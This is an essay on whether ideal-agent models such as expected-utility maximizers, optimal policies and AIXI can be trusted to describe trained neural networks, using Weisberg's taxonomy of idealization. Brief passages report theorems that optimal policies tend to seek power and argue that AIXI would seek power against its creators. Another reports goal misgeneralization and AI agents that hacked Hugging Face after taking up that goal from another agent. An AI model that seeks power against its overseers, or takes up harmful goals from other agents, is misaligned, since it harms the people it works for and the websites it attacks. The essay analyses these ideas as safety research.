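# Ideal-agent models of AI and the three kinds of idealization

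## Ideal agents, trained networks and the gap between them

An ideal agent is an imagined decision-maker that performs perfectly by some standard, however much computation that would take. Economists and game theorists have long reasoned about such agents. They are also used in much of the theory of AI safety, the research that tries to keep powerful AI systems from doing harm. Three examples come up often. The expected-utility maximizer always picks the option with the best probability-weighted result. An optimal policy is a rule of action that no other rule can beat in a given environment. AIXI, defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, is a universal learner that no computer could run.

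Nobody has built an ideal agent. The AI systems in use are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers that an automatic training process adjusts. People in the field disagree about whether we can learn anything about such networks from theorems about ideal agents. Similar disagreements are familiar in the philosophy of science, because physics, biology and economics all rely on models that everyone knows to be false.

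### Models and their targets

A model represents some part of the world, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* calls by its usual name, the target system. For example, billiard balls can model a gas, and a pair of equations can model populations of foxes and rabbits. The target of an ideal-agent model might be one particular chatbot, everything that a certain training method would produce, or any capable agent. Writers don't always specify which, and a model that fits one target badly may fit another well.

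A block sliding down a 30-degree slope with a friction coefficient μ of 0.05 accelerates at g(sin θ − μ cos θ), about 4.5 metres per second squared. The textbook version puts the block on a frictionless plane, where the acceleration is g sin θ, about 4.9. Describing the block without mentioning its colour is an abstraction, because the description is incomplete but still true. Setting μ to zero is an idealization, because the real slope has friction. Saying that the real block accelerates at roughly 4.9 is an approximation, an inexact description of the block itself. As *Moving Targets and Models of Nothing* (2025) recounts, the philosopher Martin Thomson-Jones held that idealization "requires the assertion of a falsehood", while abstraction "involves the omission of a truth".

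Abstraction and idealization are hard to keep apart in mathematics. Godfrey-Smith (2006), in *Abstractions, Idealizations, and Evolutionary Biology*, points out that a scientist who wants to "leave out" friction and still end up with an equation usually has to imagine that there is no friction. An equation with no friction term gives the same answer as one with friction set to zero. A model can also abstract from some features and idealize others. The simplest models of natural selection track gene frequencies at a single place on the chromosome, which is an abstraction, and assume an infinite population, which is an idealization. Ideal-agent models also do both. The theory of the expected-utility maximizer doesn't specify whether the agent runs on neurons or silicon, and this omission doesn't make it false, but it also assumes, falsely, that thinking uses no resources.

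Approximation raises the separate question of where an inexact description stays close to the truth. In *Approximation and Idealization*, Norton (2012) gives the example of a body of unit mass falling through a weakly resisting medium. Its exact speed is (g/k)(1 − e^(−kt)), where k measures the resistance. For small k and short times, this is nearly gt, the speed of a body falling in a vacuum. With k at 0.1 per second, gt is about 5% too high after one second and 58% too high after ten.

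Norton uses "idealization" only for the stand-in system itself, here the imaginary body in the vacuum, and he warns that a sensible-looking limit can produce a bad stand-in. As a sphere of radius 1 is stretched further and further in one direction, the ratio of its surface area to its volume approaches 3π/4, about 2.36. The limiting shape, an infinite cylinder, has a ratio of 2, so it is a poor guide to the very long shapes that lead up to it. Anyone who treats an agent with unlimited computing power as the natural limit of agents with more and more of it needs to argue that the same problem doesn't arise there.

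### The ideal agents

Expected-utility theory ranks acts under uncertainty. Each possible outcome o has a utility U(o), a number for how strongly the agent prefers it, and each act A gives each outcome a probability P_A(o). The expected utility of the act is the sum

$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o),$$

and the maximizer picks the act for which this is highest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the formula with an umbrella. Rain has a probability of 0.6. Carrying the umbrella keeps the walker dry but encumbered, worth 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it at home is worth 0 in rain and 10 in sunshine. Taking it scores 5, leaving it scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, and the maximizer takes the umbrella. Now change the utilities to 4 for dry and encumbered, 2 for wet and 8 for dry and free. The order of preference is the same, but leaving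 the umbrella now scores 4.4 against 4. Utilities therefore have to carry information about how much better one outcome is than another, as well as which is better.

A classic reason to expect an agent to maximize expected utility is the theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which Levine (2026) sets out for mathematicians new to the subject in *Math for AI Safety*. Suppose an agent can compare any two lotteries over outcomes, has no circular preferences, doesn't reverse its preferences abruptly under tiny changes in probability, and keeps the same preference between two lotteries when both are mixed with a third in the same proportion. Then some utility function exists such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The theorem concerns only preferences. *Ideal agent*, a wiki page by Dovetail, a research group that studies the structure of agents,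 distinguishes this behavioural reading from a structural one, in which a utility maximizer is an algorithm that maximizes utility by construction. A system could fit the behavioural description without containing anything that resembles a utility function.

Most decisions come in sequences, and the standard mathematical setting for them is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state from the present state and action, and a reward for each state. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. A policy π assigns an action to every state. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, work in this setting with finitely many states and actions. The value of a policy from state s is its expected discounted reward,

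$$V^{\pi}_R(s,\gamma) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} R(s_t)\;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right],$$

and a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value from any state.

In a small example of the formula, an agent starts in a state with no reward. Going left leads immediately to a room that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. Going right leads through an empty corridor to a room that gives 2 at every step forever. Left is worth γ/(1 − γ) and right is worth 2γ²/(1 − γ), so going right is better whenever γ exceeds one half. At γ = 0.9 the values are 9 and 16.2, while at γ = 0.4 the optimal policy is to go left. This agent always knows which state it is in. In the partially observable version that Levine uses, the agent receives only noisy observations, keeps a probability distribution over hidden states, and chooses based on everything it has seen and done so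 far.

AIXI drops the assumption that the agent knows the rules of its environment. It starts by assigning a probability to every computable environment, giving simpler ones more weight. It updates these probabilities as evidence comes in and chooses actions with high expected reward under them. AIXI itself is uncomputable, so no machine in any of those environments could implement it.

### What training produces

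A current AI system starts as a network that learns to predict text. Given a stretch of writing, it outputs a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Training adjusts the network's parameters to lower its average surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The surprise is 0.69 for a token given a probability of one half and 4.6 for one given a probability of one hundredth. According to Levine, developers then train the network to follow instructions and satisfy human preferences. More recently they have added "character training", which shapes personality and values, and reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding tasks where a program can check the answer. Reinforcement learning scores the network's behaviour with a numerical reward and adjusts the network so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely.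 The resulting system can carry out long projects when connected to a browser or a command line.

This procedure does not install a utility function, a table of states or a list of possible worlds. Each ideal agent, however, has four things by definition.

| | Expected-utility maximizer | Optimal policy | AIXI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | An exact probability for every outcome of every act | None needed: the policy already fits the true transition probabilities | Exact updating over every computable environment |
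| Planning | Compares every available act | Does at least as well as every other policy | Weighs all future courses of action |
| Objective | One utility function | One reward function | Maximum total reward, with the reward signal arriving alongside each observation |
| Boundary | Acts are logically independent of states of the world | The agent touches the world only through its actions | A strict split between agent and environment |

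A trained network falls short of the ideal on each row, for different reasons. Exact belief takes too much computation. To update correctly on one observation, an agent must sum over every state the world might be in, and a world described by just 100 yes-or-no facts has about 10^30 states. The network instead produces its probabilities with a fixed amount of computation per token. Training pushes those probabilities towards the true distribution of human writing, but they are probabilities about text, and nothing in the training forces them to form one consistent picture of the world.

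Planning fails for a similar reason. An agent with two actions in each of 100 states has 2^100 possible policies. Algorithms can find the best one without trying them all, but they need the complete set of states and transitions, which nobody has for a day's work on the internet. A network that reasons in text before it acts may consider only several plans.

The lack of a fixed objective is harder to establish. Levine notes that a network trained on a reward often does not adopt that reward as its goal, especially when its working environment differs from its training environment. He points to experiments by Langosco and colleagues on goal misgeneralization, in which a trained agent competently pursues something other than what its designers rewarded. Agents can also adopt goals from other agents. When AI agents broke into the website Hugging Face in July 2026, hundreds of them, by Levine's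 account, had adopted the goal of hacking it from another AI agent, and no human had set that goal. A defender of the utility picture can reply that a deeper, constant preference explains the adoption, such as a preference for going along with messages of a certain kind. That may be right, but someone would then have to find that preference and show that it doesn't change.

The remaining idealization is the boundary between an agent and its environment. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an informal survey of the obstacles to a theory of real-world agents, contrasts a man playing a video game with a woman playing real life. The man is outside the game, interacts with it only through a controller, and can hold all of it in his head. The woman is part of the world she acts on. She has no clean input and output channels, is smaller than her environment, can reason about and change herself, and is made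 of the same stuff as everything around her. A deployed network is in her position. It runs on physical machines, it may write files that it reads back later, and text it publishes can end up in its successors' training data.

### The objection and its limits

Turner and colleagues wrote partly to answer the charge that people who fear power-seeking machines are projecting human instincts onto software. They proved theorems about what optimal policies tend to do, treating optimality as a reasonable way to formalize "highly intelligent agents". This leaves the problem of extending the results from optimal policies to learned ones, which they defer to future work. They also make no claim about when large-scale power-seeking by AI might become plausible.

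The objection to ideal-agent theory concerns that step. The theory's theorems have the form "if an agent is optimal, or maximizes expected utility, then it does such-and-such". A trained network doesn't satisfy the "if", so the theorem, though true, implies nothing about the network and can't support forecasts about it. Levine, who is sympathetic to the theory, calls its assumption of unbounded compute "a serious drawback", and *Embedded Agency* finds the assumption that the agent is outside its world throughout the best current theories of rational agency.

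This is logically correct, but it would also rule out the frictionless plane. No real slope satisfies that "if" either, yet the model predicts the acceleration of a real block to within a tenth. The physicist has a reason, which the theorem alone doesn't supply, to think that friction makes little difference to this quantity on this slope. Since the logical gap is the same in both cases, the useful dispute is about whether anyone has a comparable reason to think that agents' departures from the ideal make little difference.

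Falsehood alone is a poor test of a model because good and bad models both contain falsehoods. Godfrey-Smith argues that an idealization's merit depends on its purpose, so even a description very far from the truth can be useful, and closeness to the truth doesn't guarantee usefulness. Norton makes the same point with a clay brick, which can stand in for a wooden block in questions about how blocks stack but not about how they float. An optimal policy might be a fair stand-in for a network in questions about which resources would help with most tasks, but useless for predicting how the network will respond to a rude customer.

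The fit can also change over time. Levine reports that, on one suite of software tasks, AI systems in 2019 succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a skilled human seconds, and by May 2026 they did so on tasks that take about sixteen hours. A system that succeeds more often is closer to optimal on those tasks, but the stretched sphere is a reason not to assume that it is closer in every other respect.

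Ideal agents are sometimes used as standards rather than descriptions. As a theory of how people do choose, expected-utility theory makes faulty predictions in many real situations. It can also be a theory of how people should choose, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that the failed predictions don't settle that question. Dovetail likewise treats the uncomputable agent as a useful standard of comparison for computable ones. Showing that networks aren't utility maximizers refutes only the claim that they are, so a critic should first check that someone has made that claim.

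Modellers still have to justify their idealizations. Godfrey-Smith describes a characteristic mistake in which a scientist pretends that some features of a system don't exist, does well with the simplified description, and concludes that the features really aren't there. The parallel mistake with AI would be to assume that a network contains a utility function because utility functions are convenient for describing it. Philosophers disagree about what it takes to avoid such mistakes. On a demanding view, a false assumption is justified only if someone can replace it with a truer one and show that the conclusion still holds. But the philosophers Robert Batterman and Collin Rice have discussed idealizations that nobody can remove without dismantling the model. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, argue from examples in physics that the usual account of this correcting process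 has itself become too idealized, and that scientists have other ways to justify inferences from a model to the world. The right check depends on why the modeller made the false assumption, and philosophers of science distinguish three such reasons.

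## Three reasons for using a false model

Philosophers of science agree that scientists distort their theories on purpose, but give very different accounts of why. Weisberg (2007) argued in *Three Kinds of Idealization* that these accounts describe three separate practices. In Galilean idealization, a scientist accepts a false assumption to get an answer now and plans to correct it later. In minimalist idealization, she accepts one to isolate the causes of a phenomenon. In multiple-models idealization, she keeps several models that contradict each other, because no single model does everything she needs. Elliott-Graves and Weisberg (2014) later concluded in *Idealization* that idealization isn't a unified concept, since each type has its own justification.

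### Galilean idealization

A Galilean idealizer simplifies a problem because the accurate version is too hard to solve. Rohwer and Rice (2013), in *Hypothetical Pattern Idealization and Explanatory Models*, point out that this practical justification disappears once better computers or mathematics make the accurate version solvable. Anyone who keeps using the simple model after that needs a different reason.

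Galileo wanted to know how bodies fall when nothing resists them. He had no vacuum, so he studied systems with as little resistance as he could find and assumed that a vacuum would behave in nearly the same way. Later experimenters could pump out the air and check. Theorists can also put the air back on paper. For Norton's weakly resisted falling body, Bakshi (2022), in *Close Idealizations of the Galilean Kind*, expands the exact speed into a series,

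$$v(t) = gt - \frac{g k t^2}{2} + \frac{g k^2 t^3}{6} - \dots,$$

whose first term is the speed in a vacuum. With k at 0.1 per second, that term gives 9.80 metres per second after one second. Adding the second term brings the figure down to 9.31, and adding the third gives 9.326, which agrees with the exact answer to three decimal places.

Weisberg's modern example of Galilean idealization is computational chemistry. Nobody can exactly solve the equation that governs the electrons in a molecule with two or more of them. A common starting point, the Hartree-Fock method, treats each electron as if it moved in the average field of all the others. Real electrons repel each other from moment to moment, and ignoring this can cause large errors. For fluorine, the method gives the molecule a higher energy than two separate atoms, which would mean that fluorine gas falls apart. Chemists restore the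 missing behaviour in stages, and each stage takes more computing time. With one widely used correction, doubling the size of the molecule multiplies that time by about 128. As computers have improved, chemists have used the extra power to remove simplifications, as a Galilean idealizer should.

Weisberg took this account from the philosopher Ernan McMullin, who argued in 1985 that successful corrections are evidence for a model. If a model fit the observations but did not resemble the real object at all, McMullin wrote, there would be no reason for reversing a simplifying assumption to work as it does (quoted in Saatsi 2015, *Models, Idealisations, and Realism*).

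Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the atom is a good case. In it, an electron orbits a nucleus that never moves, as if the nucleus had infinite mass. On that assumption, a helium atom that has lost one of its two electrons should emit light at exactly four times the frequencies of the corresponding hydrogen lines. The spectroscopist Alfred Fowler objected that the measured ratio was 4.0016. Bohr then gave the nuclei their real masses, which made them move slightly, and calculated a ratio of 4.00163. He couldn't have tuned this correction to fit, because physicists already knew the masses. Luo and Chua describe another correction, which Arnold Sommerfeld made in 1916 by adding relativity to the model. It accounted for fine splittings in hydrogen's lines.

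Physicists nevertheless abandoned Bohr's orbits, because electrons don't travel on orbits at all. McMullin's test had shown that the model got something right about masses, charges and energy levels, but not that the rest of it was true. Likewise, an ideal-agent model that improved when someone corrected it could still be wrong in other respects.

Philosophers disagree about how far a Galilean idealizer has to correct a model. Weisberg describes the ultimate goal as a complete representation of the target. Luo and Chua argue that if only a complete representation could justify the Bohr model, the model had no justification in the 1920s, when nobody knew what was inside a proton. They read McMullin as asking for gradual correction, in which the better model may contain idealizations of its own and each correction helps to show where the original model can be trusted. Gradual correction is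 the only usable standard for AI at present, since nobody has a complete account of how a large network reaches its decisions.

### Minimalist idealization

A minimalist idealizer tries to explain something by including only the factors that, in Weisberg's words, "make a difference to the occurrence and essential character of the phenomenon". More detail would obscure the explanation, so these idealizations are meant to be permanent, even if faster computers make a more detailed model possible.

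Weisberg's example is the Ising model, which Ernst Ising studied in the 1920s to understand magnetism in metals such as iron. The model replaces the metal with a grid of points, each of which is either "up" or "down". Two neighbours that match have less energy than two that differ, and heat flips points at random. Although the model contains no electrons and no chemistry, a two-dimensional grid behaves like a magnet. Below a definite temperature most of the points line up, and above it the common direction disappears.

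Points arranged along a single line have no such temperature. Flipping a stretch of any length creates only two mismatched pairs, one at each end, so even a little heat destroys the order. On a two-dimensional grid, the number of mismatched pairs grows with the boundary of the flipped patch, so flipping a large patch takes a lot of energy. Whether the model magnetizes therefore depends on whether neighbours interact and whether they do so in more than one dimension.

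In his 2009 book *Depth*, Michael Strevens proposed a test for claims that some factor makes no difference. We start with a causal model from which the phenomenon follows, and remove one factor. If the phenomenon still follows from what is left, the factor was not a difference-maker, and the explanation is better without it. Otherwise, we put the factor back. We repeat this until no more factors can be removed.

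Strevens and Weisberg both apply this thinking to Boyle's law, the rule that halving the volume of a gas at a fixed temperature doubles its pressure. A molecule of mass m that moves back and forth with speed v along a box of length L hits the same wall every 2L/v seconds. Each time it transfers a momentum of 2mv, so its average push on the wall is mv²/L. Summing over N molecules and dividing by the wall's area gives

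$$PV = N m \langle v^2 \rangle,$$

where ⟨v²⟩ is the average squared speed in that direction. Temperature fixes the right-hand side, so when the volume halves the pressure has to double.

This derivation of Boyle's law assumes that the molecules never hit each other, whereas a molecule of ordinary air has billions of collisions a second. A collision may speed up one molecule and slow down the other, but it doesn't change their total momentum and energy, and in a thin gas at a steady temperature, collisions don't change the spread of speeds near the wall. Adding collisions to the derivation therefore gives the same law, so they are not difference-makers. Strevens concludes that an idealized model has a true part, which states the difference-makers, and a false part, which points out what doesn't matter. On this view, a physicist who sets collisions to zero is telling her readers that collisions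 are irrelevant to Boyle's law.

The omitted factors are irrelevant only within limits. At a thousand atmospheres, nitrogen takes up about twice the volume that Boyle's law predicts, largely because the molecules' own size matters at that pressure. A factor that makes no difference to one phenomenon can also make a great difference to another. Collisions between molecules, for example, are the reason the smell of coffee takes so long to cross a still room. Strevens's procedure by itself shows only what follows from a model. Evidence about real gases is needed to show that the factors kept in the model are the ones at work in those gases.

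### Multiple-models idealization

Some scientists build several related models with incompatible assumptions and don't expect a single best one to emerge. They usually do this because improving a model in one way often makes it worse in another. The biologist Richard Levins argued in 1966, for example, that a more precise model tends to apply to fewer cases.

Weisberg's example is the US National Weather Service, which used three models of the atmosphere in its forecasting, each with different false assumptions. The Service wanted the most accurate forecasts it could get and found that running all three worked best. Averaging could explain why. If three models forecast highs of 17, 20 and 25 degrees and the day reaches 21, the average forecast of 20.7 is closer than any of the three. This depends on the models erring in different directions, because averaging wouldn't remove a fault that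 all three shared.

Faster computers won't remove the trade-offs between precision and generality, so a practice based on those trade-offs should last. The case for using several weather models is less secure. If someone built one model that forecast better than the three together, a weather service that cared only about accuracy would no longer need the others.

### The same equation with two justifications

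Weisberg's definitions classify reasons rather than models. He shows this with a chemical bond. Chemists often treat the bond between two atoms as a spring, which pulls back with a force proportional to how far it has been stretched. If k is the stiffness of the spring, the atoms vibrate at the frequency

$$\nu = \frac{1}{2\pi}\sqrt{\frac{k}{\mu}}, \qquad \mu = \frac{m_1 m_2}{m_1 + m_2},$$

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the atoms. One chemist uses the spring because calculating the full set of forces in the molecule would be too much work. Her idealization is Galilean. Another chemist uses it because he thinks that a stiffness and two masses are what really matters about a vibrating bond, and that the rest is extraneous. His idealization is minimalist, although he writes down the same equation.

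The two chemists need different evidence. According to quantum mechanics, a perfect spring has evenly spaced energy levels. In hydrogen chloride, climbing one level from the lowest takes 2,886 units of energy, in the units that spectroscopists use, so the spring model predicts 5,772 for two levels and 8,658 for three. The measured values are 5,668 and 8,347, so the error grows from 1.8% to 3.7%. The Galilean chemist has to show that a correction closes this gap. She can add a term that makes the spring weaken as it stretches, and choose its size to fit the first two measurements. The corrected model then predicts 8,346 for the third, one unit below the measured value.

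The minimalist chemist claimed only that stiffness and mass set the frequency, not that he could predict the third rung, so he doesn't need this correction. Deuterium is a form of hydrogen with twice the mass and almost the same chemistry, so if he's right, replacing the hydrogen with deuterium should lower the first step from 2,886 to about 2,070. The measured value is 2,091. If the frequency had stayed the same, his explanation would have been wrong, and adding detail to the model would not have fixed it.

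A model's equations don't show which kind of idealization it involves. A theorem about optimal policies looks the same whether the person citing it treats perfect planning as a temporary simplification or as the essential feature. But the classification isn't a matter of taste, because each reason for using the model comes with a claim about the world. Someone who switches reasons when one runs into trouble has to support the new claim.

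### What a perfect model would be like

Each reason for idealizing also goes with what Weisberg calls a representational ideal, an idea of what the modeller ultimately wants. These ideals govern what a model should include and how closely it should match its target. Weisberg discusses five, and the hydrogen chloride bond can illustrate all of them.

- Completeness: the model should include every property of the target and every outside influence on it, as accurately as possible. For the bond, this would mean both nuclei, all eighteen electrons and the surrounding gas.
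- Simplicity: the model should include as little as it can while still behaving roughly like the target. Two balls and a spring will do for a first chemistry class.
- Primary causes: the model should include the main causal factors and nothing else, which here means the stiffness and the masses.
- Maximal predictive power: only the accuracy of the output counts. A formula fitted to thousands of measurements would be fine even if nobody knew why it worked.
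- Generality: the model should cover as many systems as possible, including ones that don't exist. The spring covers bonds that no chemist has ever made.

Galilean idealization serves the ideal of completeness. Nobody reaches this ideal, but it is useful for ranking unfinished models. For example, a model in which the spring weakens is better than one in which it doesn't. Minimalist idealization serves the ideal of including the primary causes. This differs from simplicity, because the simplest model that roughly fits might leave out a main cause. Multiple-models idealization has no ideal of its own. The Weather Service wanted predictive power, while an ecologist might keep one model for its precision about a particular lake and another for its generality.

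Ideal-agent models do best on generality. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem applies to anything whose preferences satisfy its conditions, including people, firms and machines. But a very general model can still predict little about any one system, so the theorem's breadth is not evidence that it will predict a particular network's behaviour.

### Objections to the taxonomy

McMullin and Strevens both think that someone must either correct a false assumption or show that it concerns a factor that makes no difference. The philosopher Angela Potochnik disagrees. In a 2017 book, she described idealizations as "rampant" and "unchecked", and argued that scientists put little effort into removing them or even controlling their influence. In *Abandoning Veritism*, she points out that scientists still explain the behaviour of gases with the ideal gas law where they could use a more realistic treatment,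 and that evolutionary ecologists still build models in which successful strategies simply spread, although they could model the genes. These practices would be hard to understand if every idealization were a shortcut awaiting correction.

In Potochnik's view, such idealizations help because they are false. Game theory can explain cooperation between bacteria and between governments as the same pattern, in which both sides gain from an exchange. If a biologist replaces the simple assumption about how strategies spread with the bacteria's actual genetics, the model becomes more accurate about bacteria, but it no longer applies to governments and the common pattern is hard to see. Strevens would also leave out the genetics, but only if it makes no difference to what he is explaining. For Potochnik, it's enough that the genetics is incidental to what the researcher currently wants to know.

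If Potochnik is right, agent theorists don't have to prove that a network's limitations are unimportant. Their models would still have to meet her requirement of accuracy, just as the ideal gas law has to be roughly true of real gases even though real gases aren't made of point particles. Luo and Chua reply that her argument works only against the demand for complete correction, and that physicists do check particular idealizations, as Sommerfeld did. I think her cases also differ from many uses of ideal agents.

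Her examples explain patterns that scientists have already observed, whereas people often use ideal agents to forecast AI systems that don't exist yet. Without an observed pattern to support the model, there is more reason to check its assumptions.

Rohwer and Rice find Weisberg's taxonomy useful but complain that the minimalist category covers incompatible accounts. Weisberg puts Strevens, Nancy Cartwright and Robert Batterman in that category. Batterman explicitly denies that idealizations serve to isolate causes. He thinks they help show why the causal details of very different systems are irrelevant to the behaviour those systems share. Cartwright writes about isolating causes, but also about making the mathematics manageable and about models as fictions.

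In the Ising model, the number of dimensions in the grid determines whether the model magnetizes, but it isn't a cause in the way that heat is. So someone who calls an ideal-agent model minimalist could mean either that the same causes operate in a trained network, or that networks and ideal agents end up behaving alike although they work differently inside. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the other.

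Rohwer and Rice also propose a fourth kind of idealization, for models that describe hypothetical situations and don't aim to represent any real system accurately. Weisberg never claimed that his list was exhaustive.

### Four questions for an ideal-agent model

Despite these objections, the taxonomy gives us four questions to ask about any ideal-agent model:

1. What is false in it?
2. Why does the person using it accept the falsehood?
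3. What should happen to the conclusion when someone removes the falsehood?
4. What finding would count against the model?

The answers to the last two depend on the answer to the second.

| | Galilean | Minimalist | Multiple-models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for the falsehood | The accurate problem is too hard for now | The distorted factor makes no difference to the phenomenon | No single model meets every need |
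| Effect of removing it | Predictions improve step by step | The phenomenon remains, and disappears only if a core factor goes | Some strength of the model is lost, such as its generality |
| Evidence against the model | Corrections don't help, or the conclusion disappears | The distorted factor turns out to matter, or the target lacks the core factors | The models share an error, or one of them does better on every count |

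It's best to ask these questions about each false assumption separately, because one model can contain several kinds of idealization. A theorist might regard unlimited computing power as a temporary convenience and a single fixed utility function as the core of the explanation. The answers also depend on the system being modelled. Perfect planning is a false assumption about a chatbot but a true one about a program that has worked out every possible game of noughts and crosses.

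Removing a false assumption from a model is often difficult. Knuuttila and Morgan (2019), in *Deidealization*, argue that seeing this as just reversing the original simplification is too simple and often misguided. Scientists often start from a simple model, so there may be no fuller version to go back to. Collin Rice, in *Models Don't Decompose That Way*, argues that many of the best models can't be divided into accurate and inaccurate parts, in which case removing one assumption at a time may not reveal what each contributes.

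In the umbrella example, the walker's best option without a forecast is to take the umbrella, for an expected utility of 5. With a perfect forecast, she would take it when rain was coming and leave it when it was not, for an expected utility of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7. In general, an expected-utility maximizer never does worse, on average, by looking at free information before choosing. The false assumption is that looking takes no time, effort or money.

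Suppose a theorist applies this result to an AI agent that searches documents before it acts. If she assumed for convenience that reading is free, she should be able to add a cost for reading. The weaker conclusion is then that the agent should read the forecast only if reading costs less than 2. If she thinks the cost makes no difference, she may be right about one weather forecast, but she is wrong about an agent with a million documents to choose from. If the agent chose worse after reading an accurate forecast than without one, adding a reading cost wouldn't repair the model, because an accurate forecast doesn't lead an expected-utility maximizer to choose worse.

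## AIXI as a model to be corrected step by step

Of the three ideal agents, AIXI is the most plausible example of a Galilean idealization. Hutter published it in 2000, and he and others have been replacing its false assumptions ever since. If AIXI is like the model of a body falling in a vacuum, each replacement should bring the theory closer to agents that could exist, and most of its conclusions should survive. Some replacements do work this way, but others change what counts as a good choice, which is a bigger change than adding air resistance to the model of a falling body.

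### The equation

AIXI interacts with its environment in cycles. In cycle k it takes an action a_k and then receives an observation o_k and a numerical reward r_k. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes its choice of action in one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\left[r_k+\cdots+r_m\right]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

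The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each q is a program that represents a possible environment. U is a universal machine, a computer that can run any program, and it runs q on the agent's actions to produce observations and rewards. The last sum includes only programs whose output matches what the agent has seen so far and the future it is considering. A program of length ℓ(q) bits gets weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), so each extra bit halves the weight. The square bracket adds up the rewards from now until the final cycle m, the agent's horizon. On the left, each max picks the best action at that point, and each sum averages over what the environment might send back. They alternate because the agent chooses each action after seeing the result of the previous one.

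Suppose only two programs fit the history, one of 10 bits and one of 12. Their weights are in the ratio 4 to 1, so the agent gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Under both programs, lever A gives a reward of 0.5 per cycle. Lever B gives nothing under the shorter program and 1 per cycle under the longer one. With one cycle left, the expected reward is 0.5 for A and 0.2 for B, so the agent pulls A. With n cycles left, it could try B once and switch to A if B gives nothing. This plan has an expected reward of 0.2n + 0.8 × 0.5(n − 1) = 0.6n − 0.4, compared with 0.5n for pulling A throughout. Trying B is therefore better whenever more than four cycles remain. AIXI explores without any built-in curiosity, and it stops exploring when there is nothing useful left to find out.

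### The false assumptions

The equation contains five idealizations, or four and a free choice that turns out to matter just as much.

- Unlimited computation. The last sum covers infinitely many programs, including some that run forever without printing anything, and no algorithm can identify all of those. AIXI also never has to guess at a mathematical fact, a gap that the theory of logical induction tries to fill.
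- A sealed boundary. The agent's actions enter U from outside, and no program computes them. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, models the agent and the environment as two machines that exchange symbols on shared tapes, and neither can reach the other's private working tape.
- No self-modification. Every later max in the formula belongs to the same AIXI. No action can turn the agent into one that chooses differently.
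- An external reward signal. The environment supplies the reward as a number, and the agent cares about nothing else.
- A freely chosen universal machine. A program that is short on one machine may be long on another. Hutter allows "any reasonable U".

### Limiting the computation

Hutter corrected for unlimited computation with an agent called AIXItl, which considers only programs of at most l bits and runs each for at most t steps per cycle. Each program proposes an action and estimates the reward it will earn, and AIXItl follows the program with the highest estimate. It uses only programs for which it has found a formal proof that their estimates are never too high. Hutter showed that AIXItl is more intelligent, by a formal ordering of agents, than any other agent with the same limits.

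AIXItl is computable, but its computing time per cycle is of the order of t × 2^l. There are about 10^30 programs of 100 bits, the length of a dozen characters of text, and a computer performing 10^18 steps a second would need more than 30,000 years to run each of them for one step. AIXItl also needs a system for proving theorems. *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (2018) adds that, unlike AIXI, AIXItl needs rewards that are never negative.

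This is still the kind of correction McMullin had in mind. Luo and Chua's main example of it is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT. The more realistic van der Waals equation,

$$\left(P+\frac{an^2}{V^2}\right)(V-nb)=nRT,$$

has a constant a for the attraction between molecules and a constant b for the space they occupy. As a and b shrink to zero it turns into the ideal gas law, which tells physicists that they can trust the simple law at low pressure and high temperature. In AIXItl, t and l play the same role, and AIXI is the limiting case in which both are infinite. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, note that theorists can prove convergence of this sort in some cases, depending on the strength of the proof system.

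A physicist can calculate how far a gas at a given pressure departs from the ideal law, but nobody can write a general formula for how large t and l must be to bring AIXItl within, say, 5% of AIXI. AIXItl does approach AIXI as t and l grow, but such a formula would let a programmer compute AIXI's expected rewards to any accuracy, which is impossible.

Joel Veness, Hutter and colleagues gave up the guarantee in 2011 to get a program that runs. The program predicts with context tree weighting, a method from data compression. It considers only patterns in which the next bit depends on a limited number of recent bits, rather than all programs, and gives simpler patterns more weight. There are 458,330 such patterns for up to five recent bits, and the method averages over all of them by updating six table entries for each new bit. The program plans by Monte Carlo search, simulating randomly sampled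 futures. It spends most of its simulations on actions that have done well so far or that it has rarely tried.

Hutter, a co-author of that work, reports that the same program learned tic-tac-toe, Pacman and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. This was good evidence that a planner combined with a predictor biased toward simplicity can learn several different small games. It was weaker evidence about AIXI, because AIXI's universality comes from including every computable environment, and the program left out nearly all of them. Hutter thought it would be "sensational" if a single algorithm learned hundreds of arcade games. In 2015, DeepMind researchers came fairly close by training one neural-network design separately on each of 49 Atari games, but they did not develop that design by correcting AIXI.

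### Changing the goal

Wyeth and Hutter also replace AIXI's sum of rewards with a utility function over the whole history of actions and observations. An agent's goal could then depend, for example, on what it has observed rather than on a numerical reward. The change is partly motivated by the argument that AIXI would seek power at its creators' expense whatever rewards they gave it. Wyeth and Hutter prove that an optimal policy still exists if the utility function is continuous, which means roughly that very late events can change the utility only slightly.

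Without that condition, there may be no best policy at all. Suppose an agent can press a button once and gets a utility of 1 − 1/t for pressing it in cycle t. Pressing in cycle 10 gives 0.9 and pressing in cycle 100 gives 0.99. Pressing one cycle later always gives more, but an agent that never presses gets nothing.

The more general theory also needs an interpretation of the probability missing from AIXI's beliefs. Since some programs stop producing output, the probabilities of the possible next observations can add up to less than 1. Theorists usually treat the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter don't think there are strong arguments for this and suggest treating the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next.

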